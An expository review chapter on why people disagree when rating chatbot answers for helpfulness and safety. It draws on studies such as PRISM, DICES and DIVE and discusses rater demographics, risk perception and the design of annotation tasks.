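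*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) studied chatbots built to be left-wing or right-wing. Participants given a chatbot designed for the other side felt politically further from it than participants given a matching one, but the two groups' answers overlapped a good deal. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the opposing chatbot would report the greater distance only about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

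A chatbot that leans towards the other political side can still influence people's views. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats who talked to a conservative-leaning model about topics that conservatives usually support became more favourable to those topics than Democrats who talked to a neutral model.

These studies measured impressions and changes of opinion, not the choices between answers that raters make when they produce preference data. To find out how much loyalty affects those choices, researchers could show raters identical answers and randomly vary which party's chatbot had supposedly written them. Because the answers would be identical, their quality could not explain a preference that followed the label.

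## What people want from an assistant: why judgements of helpfulness differ

Whether an answer is helpful depends on what the person wants it for, and two people may want different things even when they type the same words. Suppose a newcomer to a street asks a chatbot, "My neighbour wrote online that it was quieter here before we moved in. What should I say?" One person who sends this message wants a reply to paste into the forum, and another wants to work out whether to reply at all. Offensiveness doesn't depend on purpose in this way, because a comment can offend a reader who wanted nothing from it.

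People with the same purpose can still disagree about whether an answer is helpful. Someone who has moderated a forum doesn't need an explanation of how to report a post. People also differ in whether they want sympathy first or a blunt answer, and in how long they want the answer to be. Some will find it wise to be reminded that a neighbour may only have been complaining about noise, while others will feel lectured.

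There is less evidence about why people disagree on helpfulness than about why they disagree on offence. Researchers studying offence have changed what raters knew about a writer, prompted raters to recall their own experiences and measured their moral values. Studies of helpfulness mostly record which answer people chose and, at best, their age, ethnicity or country.

### Different questions or different judgements

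If a model is better at some subjects than others, two groups can rank it differently even if they agree about every answer. Suppose everyone prefers model X to its rival 70% of the time on cooking and 40% of the time on politics. Group A asks about cooking in 80% of its conversations and about politics in the rest, and group B does the reverse. X then wins 64% of group A's comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4) but only 46% of group B's.

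Groups use chatbots for different things. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that, among regular users, men had 48% higher odds than women of using them for practical tasks and about 32% lower odds of using them for personal support. Each extra ten years of age multiplied the odds of seeking personal support by 0.74, so a 65-year-old's odds would be about 30% of a 25-year-old's (0.74⁴).

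*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people asked AI models and how they judged the answers. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message in at most about 50 words. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest.

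Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted who raised them. After controlling for the type of conversation, they found that 11% of the effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

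But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. In 84% of the small clusters of similar messages, participants' backgrounds were at least as mixed as random sampling would make them. One cluster, "Does God exist?", had seven religious and seven non-religious participants, which is too few to compare the two groups. Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed within such clusters, so topics can't fully explain the differences. However, the conversations were live, so people who asked the same question were usually judging different answers.

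The ranking of the models changed with who rated them. Palm-2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in open ones, and claude-2 did the opposite.

These regional shifts could reflect different tastes, different topics or chance. Kirk and colleagues gave the three types of conversation equal weight, but people from different regions could still raise different topics within each type. Rankings based on random samples of 100 people were also noisy, especially among the top ten models. The British and American samples made up at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, so the samples from other regions were fairly small. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset,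 criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries.

PRISM gives clearer evidence that individuals differ. Even the most popular model among the American sample had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating in a set of four answers, compared with 25% by luck alone. Before the conversations, participants also said what they wanted from an AI model. Nearly everyone wanted it to be factual, fluent and helpful (averages of 86 to 89 out of 100). They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

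### An age gap without an explanation

The largest evaluation of chatbots by social group comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or declared a tie.

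Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second among the younger group and tenth among the older group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the favourite of older people in both countries.

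The statistical model estimated the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so ethnicity and politics don't fully explain the age gap. It didn't account for differences between individual raters, but that matters little here because there was only about one comparison per person. Many of the lower-ranked AI models were statistically indistinguishable, though, so even a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places in the ranking.

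Petrova and colleagues did not test why age matters. Each participant judged two models on the same conversation, but young and old people may have had different conversations. About 13% of conversations were about health, and if older people had more of those, a model that is good on health would rank higher with them even if all ages judged its answers alike. Older people also declared more ties than the youngest group (12.5% against 9.7%), and the gap was wider for how well the models did the task (39% against 32%). Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have a different idea of what AI should accomplish. Older people may also have asked easier questions, which both models answered well.

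### Splitting over the same two answers

When several raters see the same request and the same two answers, differences in topic can't explain their disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of this kind in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five raters for each of about 12,000. Raters disagreed about which answer was better for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

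To find out why, the researchers read samples of these pairs and named the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Mainly a question of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Style of creative writing | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | What the user meant |
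| Technical level | 10% | 10% | What the user knows |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Whether raters noticed, and how much they minded |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% | Values |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Values and tone |
| Claiming to be unable to answer | 4% | 4% | What the model can do |

The last column is an interpretation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count technical level as a difference in style, and they attribute the differences in style to individual taste. But a beginner who can't follow a technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat has a better reason than taste for rejecting it. Raters can also disagree because a request is unclear. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a reliable database and the other displayed a command prompt, so a rater had to guess which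 the user wanted.

Taste is mostly about what people want for themselves, while values are also about what anyone should get. Someone who likes a 53-word answer about gold and silver necklaces has no reason to mind if another person gets the 356-word version. But a rater who thinks it is wrong to hit animals may object to a chatbot telling anyone about "acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet". Taste and values can be hard to tell apart when a rater is comparing two refusals. A rater who prefers a brief apology to a correction of the user's assumptions may dislike the lecturing or disagree with the moral view behind it.

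In these figures, raters disagreed over taste more often than over values, but that depends on the requests in each dataset. At least some of the requests in MultiPref came from a collection designed to test whether models avoid harm, which probably explains why refusals caused so much more disagreement there than in HelpSteer2.

The researchers also inferred these causes without asking the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a length difference in a pair that split the raters may not have caused the split. It would help to check how often answers differed as much in length when raters agreed. Some splits must also be due to chance. If each of four raters has an 88% chance of choosing the better answer, they will not all agree on about 40% of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴). Chance is a less likely explanation for the 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 where raters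 strongly preferred opposite answers.

The results also do not show which social groups disagree, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not compare groups of raters. They do connect the disagreement over refusals with earlier findings that background affects judgements of offence. Most of the requests came from other people's conversations with chatbots, so raters were judging what would help a stranger. Two raters who want the same things for themselves may imagine that stranger differently.

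Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their own requests, avoids this problem. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 128,000 Arena votes to estimate how much users' tastes differ. It assumes that tastes for most features of an answer follow a bell curve across users. For tables, the curve has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The average user therefore likes tables slightly, but 42% of the curve lies below zero, so about 42% of users would choose an otherwise identical answer without a table. By the same reasoning, 46% dislike emoji.

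Only 9% prefer shorter answers, which adds to the doubt about whether length caused so many of the splits. An estimated 16% of users put no weight on accuracy as judged by another AI model. Some of these users may not have been able to spot wrong answers, and the AI judge may sometimes have been mistaken.

Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as if it came from a different person, so their estimated spread in tastes may include changes in one person's taste between requests. Someone might want a table for a comparison of phones but plain prose for advice about a break-up. The estimates also don't show how tastes differ between social groups. *Personality Matters* (2025) compared people by personality type, and the two types it contrasts preferred different models. "Idealists" rated Claude 3.5's helpfulness at 4.4 out of 5 and GPT-4's at 3.6, while "Rationals" rated Claude 3.5's at 3.7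 and GPT-4's at 4.3.

### When all the answers are alike

A choice between two answers can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in what the person cares about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like the chatbot to mention the strength their faith can bring, while others want a secular reply, such as that healing takes time. If every answer offered is secular, a believer and an atheist may well choose the same one, and their choices won't show that they wanted different things.

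The usual formula for reward models shows why collecting more ratings doesn't help. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r* is the value of each answer to that rater. Suppose that *r* = *wx*, where *x* is 1 if the answer mentions faith and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is how much the rater wants it to. The difference is then *w*(*x*_A − *x*_B). If only answer A mentions faith, a believer with *w* = 2 chooses it 88% of the time and an atheist with *w* = −2 chooses it 12% of the time. If neither answer mentions faith, the difference is zero whatever *w* is, and both choose A half the time. A million such comparisons would contain no information about *w*.

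Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models. The polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers selected three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map (traditional to secular-rational, or survival to self-expression). The fourth was a model's default answer. Because the researchers chose the requests and the answers, any differences had to come from how people judged them.

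In all five countries, people's preferences centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

Some of the spread among people must be noise, because each participant made only about seven choices on each axis. Even if everyone chose at random among the three selected answers, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, people's averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. So some of the other 59% of people may have fallen outside the models' range by chance. But noise can't explain why people centred on the balanced answers and the models didn't. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had selected answers that differed in values. The survey therefore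 shows that people divide over values when given the choice, but not how much values matter in ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

Developers who collect preference data usually sample the candidate answers independently, from one model or several. When the researchers sampled four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of requests got at least one traditional answer, and 30% got at least one survival-oriented one. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

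To see what a system could learn from such sets, the researchers took the opening messages from PRISM and had an AI judge choose the answer that better fitted a given value. The judge simulated a rater who held that value consistently. Models trained on its choices among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, hardly moved towards the value. Models trained on its choices among the deliberately varied answers beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. Although PRISM's participants varied widely, the answers they saw were too similar for models to learn these preferences.

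The same team built the Community Alignment dataset with varied answers. For this dataset, 3,603 people in the five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the requests, whereas each PRISM request had one rater. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

### Control over AI or connection with it

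Another way to avoid the limits of existing answers is to ask people what they would want from an ideal AI. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, starting from a theory in cultural psychology about how people see themselves. In an *independent* model of the self, people are separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while in an *interdependent* model they are part of their surroundings and adjust to them. Ge and colleagues expected people with an independent model to want control over AI, and people with an interdependent model to want a connection to it.

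They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each read about an imaginary future AI, such as one that manages a home or protects wildlife, and said what it should ideally be like:

| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over the AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with the AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
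| Prefer an AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

The Chinese participants still rated the importance of control well above the middle of the scale, and the groups differed more over connection. Cultural group explained 5% of the variance in the importance of control, 17% in the importance of connection, and 33% in a combined score from nine questions about how active and humanlike the AI should be. That last figure is far larger than the share of variance that country or ethnicity explains in ratings of offensive comments.

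One reason may be that a score from nine answers is less noisy than a single rating. People can also bring more of their own ideas to an imaginary AI than to a written comment. The Chinese participants were younger and more often male than the others, but the differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

The evidence for the theory behind the differences is weaker. A pilot study confirmed that Chinese participants were more likely than both American groups to want the environment to influence the person. But the pilot and the main survey used different participants, so nobody tested whether people with a more interdependent view of themselves also wanted a connection with AI. In the main survey, the importance of control and connection statistically accounted for about 44% of the gap between European Americans and Chinese people on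 the nine-question score. Part of that explanation is circular, because one of the nine questions is whether the AI should have a personal connection with people.

Other surveys suggest that culture is only one of several influences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender and education were as consistently related to people's wishes as cultural region was. People with a graduate or professional degree asked more often for truthfulness and caution, and less often for politeness or friendship. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that, among 148 students at a single university, those who trusted AI more leaned towards a chatbot that acted like a friend when they wanted personal advice, while those who trusted it less favoured an ordinary one. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), users in countries culturally further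 from the United States tended to see a chatbot as more human, but with only ten countries the correlation of 0.52 was not significant.

What people say they want may also be a poor guide to which answers they choose. PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity before their conversations, and afterwards said how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues found that the two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. The conversations may have changed what mattered to people, or the models may not have differed in the qualities people cared about. Ge and colleagues' participants never chose between real answers, so someone who said that AI should have no feelings might still prefer the warmer of two replies about a hostile neighbour.

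## Who might be hurt, and how badly: why judgements of safety differ

A comment can offend somebody even if it has no further consequences. But the text alone isn't enough to judge whether an AI system's output is safe. A rater also has to guess who will see it, what they will do with it and how badly somebody could get hurt, and then decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

In an invented example, someone writes to a chatbot, "A man on our neighbourhood forum keeps complaining about new families. How do I find out which house is his?" The chatbot explains how to search public property records. Neither message is offensive. Two raters both oppose intimidation and think people should be free to consult public records, but one pictures a newcomer who wants to know which neighbour to avoid, while the other pictures someone about to turn up at the man's door in a rage.

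Suppose that a confrontation does harm *h*, that the answer brings each ordinary user a benefit *b*, and that a share *q* of the people who ask are dangerous. A rater who weighs harm against benefit will call the answer unsafe if

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*b*

If both raters put *h* at 100 and *b* at 1, the answer becomes unsafe once more than about 1% of users are dangerous (1/101). The first rater thinks one user in a thousand is dangerous and answers "safe", while the second thinks it is one in fifty and answers "unsafe". They share the same values but disagree about a fact neither can check. A third rater might agree with the first that it is one in a thousand but put *h* at 2,000 and answer "unsafe", which would look the same in a dataset as the second rater's answer.

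### Chatbot conversations in India and the United States

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES, a chatbot safety dataset built from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. A pool of 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 of these conversations. A separate pool of 123 Americans, recruited to balance age and ethnicity, each rated all 350 conversations in a second set. The researchers later excluded 19 of these 123 for careless work.

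Raters answered 16 or 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered serious and immediate harm, unfair bias, misinformation, taking political sides, and breaches of company policy such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" meant the conversation counted as unsafe. Two raters who both found a reply unsafe may therefore have had different victims in mind, or none.

About 60% of the ratings of the 350 conversations were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety expert also judged each conversation and disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Experts may be thinking of the most reckless user or the company's legal risk, and ordinary raters of people like themselves. But majority voting explains some of the imbalance, because a conversation that 40% of raters find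 unsafe still counts as safe.

Safety is also a more pressing question in provoked conversations than in ordinary ones. When Petrova and colleagues asked people to compare chatbots on topics of their own choice, about 65% of the verdicts on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with about 10% of the overall verdicts.

Homan and colleagues analysed ratings from both DICES pools with a multilevel model and reported that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. That figure needs correcting because it comes from the interaction term alone, which measures how far East Asian women depart from what the separate effects of being East Asian and being a woman would predict. They also treated the term as an odds ratio, but the model is probit, which uses a different scale.

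In a probit model, each judgement has a hidden score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater answers "unsafe" if the score passes a threshold. For white men in the first round of data collection, the threshold lies 1.350 above the middle of the curve, which leaves 8.9% of the curve beyond it. For East Asian women, the published coefficients add up to −0.135 + 0.242 − 0.766 = −0.659. This puts the threshold 2.009 above the middle of their curve and leaves 2.2% beyond it. The same calculation gives the following chances of an "unsafe" rating, for a college-educated rater of typical strictness and a typical conversation:

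| Raters | First round (990 conversations) | Third round (350 other conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 23% |
| East Asian men | 7% | 34% |
| East Asian women | 2% | 17% |
| South Asian men | 13% | 67% |
| South Asian women | 34% | 87% |

In both rounds, East Asian women were less likely than East Asian men to see a problem, but they were less likely than white men to see one only in the first round. South Asian women were the strictest group in both rounds, but the evidence that gender matters more among South Asian raters than among white raters is weaker, because the 95% credible interval for that interaction includes zero.

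The South Asian figures may partly reflect nationality. The model had no term for country, and many of the South Asian raters in the first round presumably lived in India. Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone improved predictions for DICES even after accounting for ethnicity. Country of residence can't explain the third round's results, because everyone in that round lived in the United States. But that round had only 21 Asian raters of any background, so a few strict people could have produced the 67% and 87% figures.

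Homan and colleagues also tested whether groups reacted differently to more dangerous content. Experts had graded about half of the conversations from benign to extreme. Indigenous raters' chance of answering "unsafe" rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while white raters' chance rose by 11 points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, and the other groups did not clearly differ from white raters in how they reacted to more dangerous content.

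Younger raters were stricter overall, but in the conversation about looking for "the lynching tree", 67% of raters from Generation X or older saw a problem, compared with 55% of Generation Z.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Safety forms rarely specify whose safety the rater should consider. Raters for DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated images presented in *Whose View of Safety?*, answered separately about themselves and other people. Each of DIVE's 1,000 items pairs a written request with the image a model produced. The items came from a public challenge to get harmful images out of innocent-sounding requests, such as "a group of typical scientists". The researchers classed 450 as biased, 300 as sexually explicit and 250 as violent.

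The 637 raters were spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each judged about 50 items, on a scale from 0 to 4, for how harmful they found the image and how harmful other people would find it. The averages were:

| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
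| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |

("East Asian" here includes people of Middle Eastern background, because of how the researchers grouped the recruitment platform's categories.)

Every group expected others to see more harm than it did. The groups also differed less when predicting others' views than when giving their own. The gap between Black and white raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20, and the gap between women and men from 0.23 to 0.09.

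The significance tests behind these comparisons ignored stable differences between raters. If such differences made up a quarter of the variation, as in POPQUORN, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, both gaps in ratings of harm to oneself would still be more than four standard errors. The gap between women and men in ratings of harm to others would be less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Age made almost no difference. A Generation Z rater had a 50.3% chance of giving a higher rating for harm to oneself than a Generation X rater, where 50% would mean no difference.

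If all raters had pictured the same "others" and known them equally well, the gaps in the second column should have disappeared. Wang and colleagues, who studied the same ratings, suggest that raters either had different people in mind or made different assumptions about how sensitive those people were. A simpler explanation is that raters may guess at other people's reactions by starting from their own and adding a little, so some of any gap in personal reactions carries over.

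The DIVE researchers simulated small safety tests to find out which kinds of image divided the groups. For each image, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the image if, in at least half of the draws, the group's average reached the threshold for "unsafe" and the others' average did not. Of the 450 biased images, Black, Latino and South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that other raters passed. White raters passed 17 that the rest flagged. Women flagged more images than men in all three categories. Both South Asian and Black raters flagged some violent images that others passed, and South Asian raters also flagged some explicit ones.

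Repeating the draw protects against one freak result but not against unusual raters. Each image had about 32 ratings, only six or so from each ethnic group, so every draw of five used nearly the same people. Chance must therefore account for some of the 24 to 28 images. It would not explain why white raters tended to miss biased images while the other groups tended to catch them.

DIVE's raters also flagged many biased images that professionals trained in safety policy had passed. The paper takes this as a sign of blind spots in current safety testing, but the choice of images exaggerates them. The researchers favoured images on which the professionals had disagreed with one another or with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. For 366 of the 1,000 images, only the submitter had called the image unsafe, so the professionals will look lenient whoever rates the set next.

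### Paint, blood and distorted faces

DIVE's raters added written comments to about 17% of their ratings. Besides the disgust that Wang and colleagues classed as a concern for purity, the raters mentioned several things that the official categories leave out.

Some raters considered what a viewer would know. Of an image generated from the request "Red paint over man sleeping", one wrote that "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains". Another wrote that the image could seem violent but that the description says it is paint. Whether somebody sees paint or blood depends on whether they picture the person who requested the image or a stranger who comes across it online.

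Others judged the prompt as well, although their instructions were to concentrate on the image. One rater, presumably thinking about what the user had been trying to do, wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Some also marked images down for not matching the prompt.

Technical flaws also affected raters' judgements. Image models of the time often distorted faces and bodies, and raters called such images disturbing. One rater took a distorted face to be a sign of pain, while another dismissed the distortion in a different image as harmless. A rater who sees suffering in a face has a reason to call the image harmful, even though a developer would class both distortions as problems of image quality.

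Many comments reported a feeling. Fear came up most often, with 233 mentions, and sadness had 62. Another 168 comments expressed confusion. Some raters expressed fear about images they had marked as not harmful, so a person can be frightened by an image without judging it unsafe. When an image contained nudity, raters seemed to comment on that rather than on other concerns, such as stereotypes, perhaps because nudity is easier to identify. The comments come only from raters who chose to write them, though, and 90 of the 637 raters wrote more than 20 each.

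Wang and colleagues then tested whether raters were reacting to images of people like themselves. The gap between ratings for harm to oneself and harm to others was smaller for women than for men. To see whether images of women caused this difference, the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related items, but the difference hardly changed (from 0.155 to 0.140). The corresponding difference between white raters and everyone else also stayed about the same when they removed 200 items about race and nationality.

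These results don't rule out that some groups have special knowledge about particular images. For one item involving the n-word, every Black rater called the image safe and every other rater called it unsafe. But such knowledge can't easily explain a difference that persists after the relevant images are removed.

### Why some people see less danger everywhere

When groups differ in their safety judgements across many subjects, the reason may be how much danger they see in general. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) found a similar difference in a survey of 1,512 Americans about 25 hazards, from cigarette smoking to nuclear waste. White men rated the risks consistently lower than white women did, and lower than men and women of other ethnic groups.

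This became known as the white male effect, but it came mostly from about 30% of white men, who rated the risks as extremely low and pulled the average down. The other white men differed little from everyone else. The 30% were better educated, richer and more conservative than other people in the survey. They also trusted authorities more and cared less about equality.

Ignorance of science is a poor explanation for the higher ratings, because female physical scientists have also rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did. Researchers have proposed three other explanations.

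**Vulnerability.** People with less money or power are more exposed to many hazards and less able to recover from them. A woman who lives alone might read the chatbot's advice about property records and think first of a stranger at her door. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, found that Americans who felt vulnerable gave higher risk ratings. If social position explains the gap between men's and women's risk ratings, the gap should be smaller in more equal societies. Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, found no significant gender gap in Sweden, although people with foreign backgrounds still saw more risk than native Swedes.

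Someone who trusts companies and public authorities may assume these institutions will stop a dangerous user before anyone gets hurt. But people may trust institutions because they have been treated well by them, so the effect of trust on safety judgements is hard to separate from the effect of vulnerability.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argued in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that people play down dangers when admitting those dangers would threaten their group's standing. In their survey of about 1,800 Americans, white men with a hierarchical and individualist world view were especially sceptical of environmental and gun risks. Their scepticism largely accounted for the white male effect, the tendency of white men to rate risks lower than women and minorities do.

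DIVE partly fits the first explanation, because the gaps between groups were widest for harm to oneself, as expected if some people feel more exposed than others. World view could better explain why white raters missed biased images especially, because calling a stereotype harmful means accepting a claim about inequality. Neither DIVE nor DICES recorded trust, world view or how vulnerable raters felt, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right. The DICES results also don't fully match the American pattern, since East Asian men and women both saw less danger than white men in the first round.

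To separate two possible reasons why groups disagree about safety, researchers could ask raters how many users in a thousand would misuse an answer, and how many would be too many. Groups that answer the first question differently picture different users, while groups that differ only on the second tolerate different amounts of risk.

Quality checks make it harder to find the minority of raters who see little risk. The DIVE researchers manually reviewed anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in about 55 items, because a careless worker could do that and still pass the attention checks. But a sincere rater who sees little danger could answer the same way.

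## How the rating task itself creates or hides differences

Quality checks that remove lenient raters can change how much groups' ratings differ. So can the wording of the question, the instructions, the scale, the order of the items and the choice of raters. A gap between two groups' ratings may therefore come from the design of the task rather than from differences between the groups.

The rating task can create a gap between groups only if they received different forms or items, or reacted differently to the same ones. A form that raises everyone's ratings equally can't create a gap between people who all used it.

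### Offensive, hateful or toxic

Before their large survey of online comments, Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot to choose the word for the question. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic", with different people for each word, and received 225 usable answers. Two researchers sorted the answers by theme (the ranges show where the two disagreed):

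| What people look for | "Offensive" | "Hateful" | "Toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 42–44% | 55% | 58–62% |
| Attacks on identity, such as racism | 33–35% | 39–41% | 33–34% |
| Profanity | 21% | 12% | 19% |
| Threats | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Unconstructive or off-topic remarks | 3% | 0% | 9–11% |

Each word got about 75 answers, so many of these gaps could be due to chance. The clearest gap is in the last row, where about a tenth of people mentioned unconstructive remarks for "toxic" but nobody did for "hateful". Kumar and colleagues chose "toxic" because it covered the most themes.

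The wording of a rating question can determine whether two groups seem to differ. In the 2021 study of raters' attitudes by Sap and colleagues, conservatives rated swearing as more offensive than liberals did, but not as more racist. A form with only the question about racism would have shown no gap. So if conservatives are stricter in a dataset about offensiveness but not in one about hate speech, the two results don't necessarily conflict.

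The pilot compared words, not social groups, so it doesn't show whether groups understand "toxic" differently. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) measured how 170 people judged hate speech and found differences related to age and personality, which makes it more plausible that groups do understand the word differently.

### Own views or a written rule

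Instructions can also specify whose standard raters should apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish *descriptive* from *prescriptive* annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so the dataset works like an opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ratings. Röttger and colleagues say that most developers choose neither approach deliberately and end up with a mixture.

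To show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, who all judged the same 200 tweets:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

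The short definition did not increase agreement. People who had it disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their own views, which suggests they still relied on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement.

But people with the guidelines presumably still held different opinions and just didn't record them. If a rule says that complaints about newcomers aren't hateful, an immigrant who applies it correctly will mark the complaint about new families as harmless, however much it upsets her. Whoever writes the rule then has to settle the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues warn that rule writers who don't involve marginalised people may disregard minority views.

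Davani and colleagues ran a larger test of a short definition in their study of offensiveness in 21 countries. They gave half of their participants a note describing extremely offensive language as, roughly, rude or vulgar words meant to insult a person or group. Regional differences were smaller with the note (*F* = 15.22) than without it (*F* = 18.95), but the note did not remove them. *F* compares the variation between regional averages with the variation expected by chance, so a value near 1 would mean no sign of a regional difference.

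Even the narrowing may be due to chance. With eight regions, *F* values of this size have standard errors of about 3, so their difference has a standard error of about 4.4, which exceeds the observed 3.73. The note also described only the top of the five-point scale, without explaining where mild offensiveness begins. Detailed guidelines might have reduced the regional differences much more, as they did for individual differences in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

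### Habits with rating scales

Many people have a *response style*, a habit that affects which numbers they pick regardless of the question. Some prefer the ends of the scale, some stay near the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement. *Clusters of cultures* cites a finding that people in Spain, Italy and Greece have a stronger habit of agreeing than people in Germany, France and England. Americans may choose the ends of a scale more often than people from some other cultures, according to *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* warns that such habits can also produce false differences between ethnic groups within the United States.

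In an invented example, people in countries A and B feel exactly the same about 100 comments. They find 60 harmless, 30 moderately offensive and 10 extremely offensive. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and people in B avoid both ends:

| Country | Harmless | Moderate | Extreme | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

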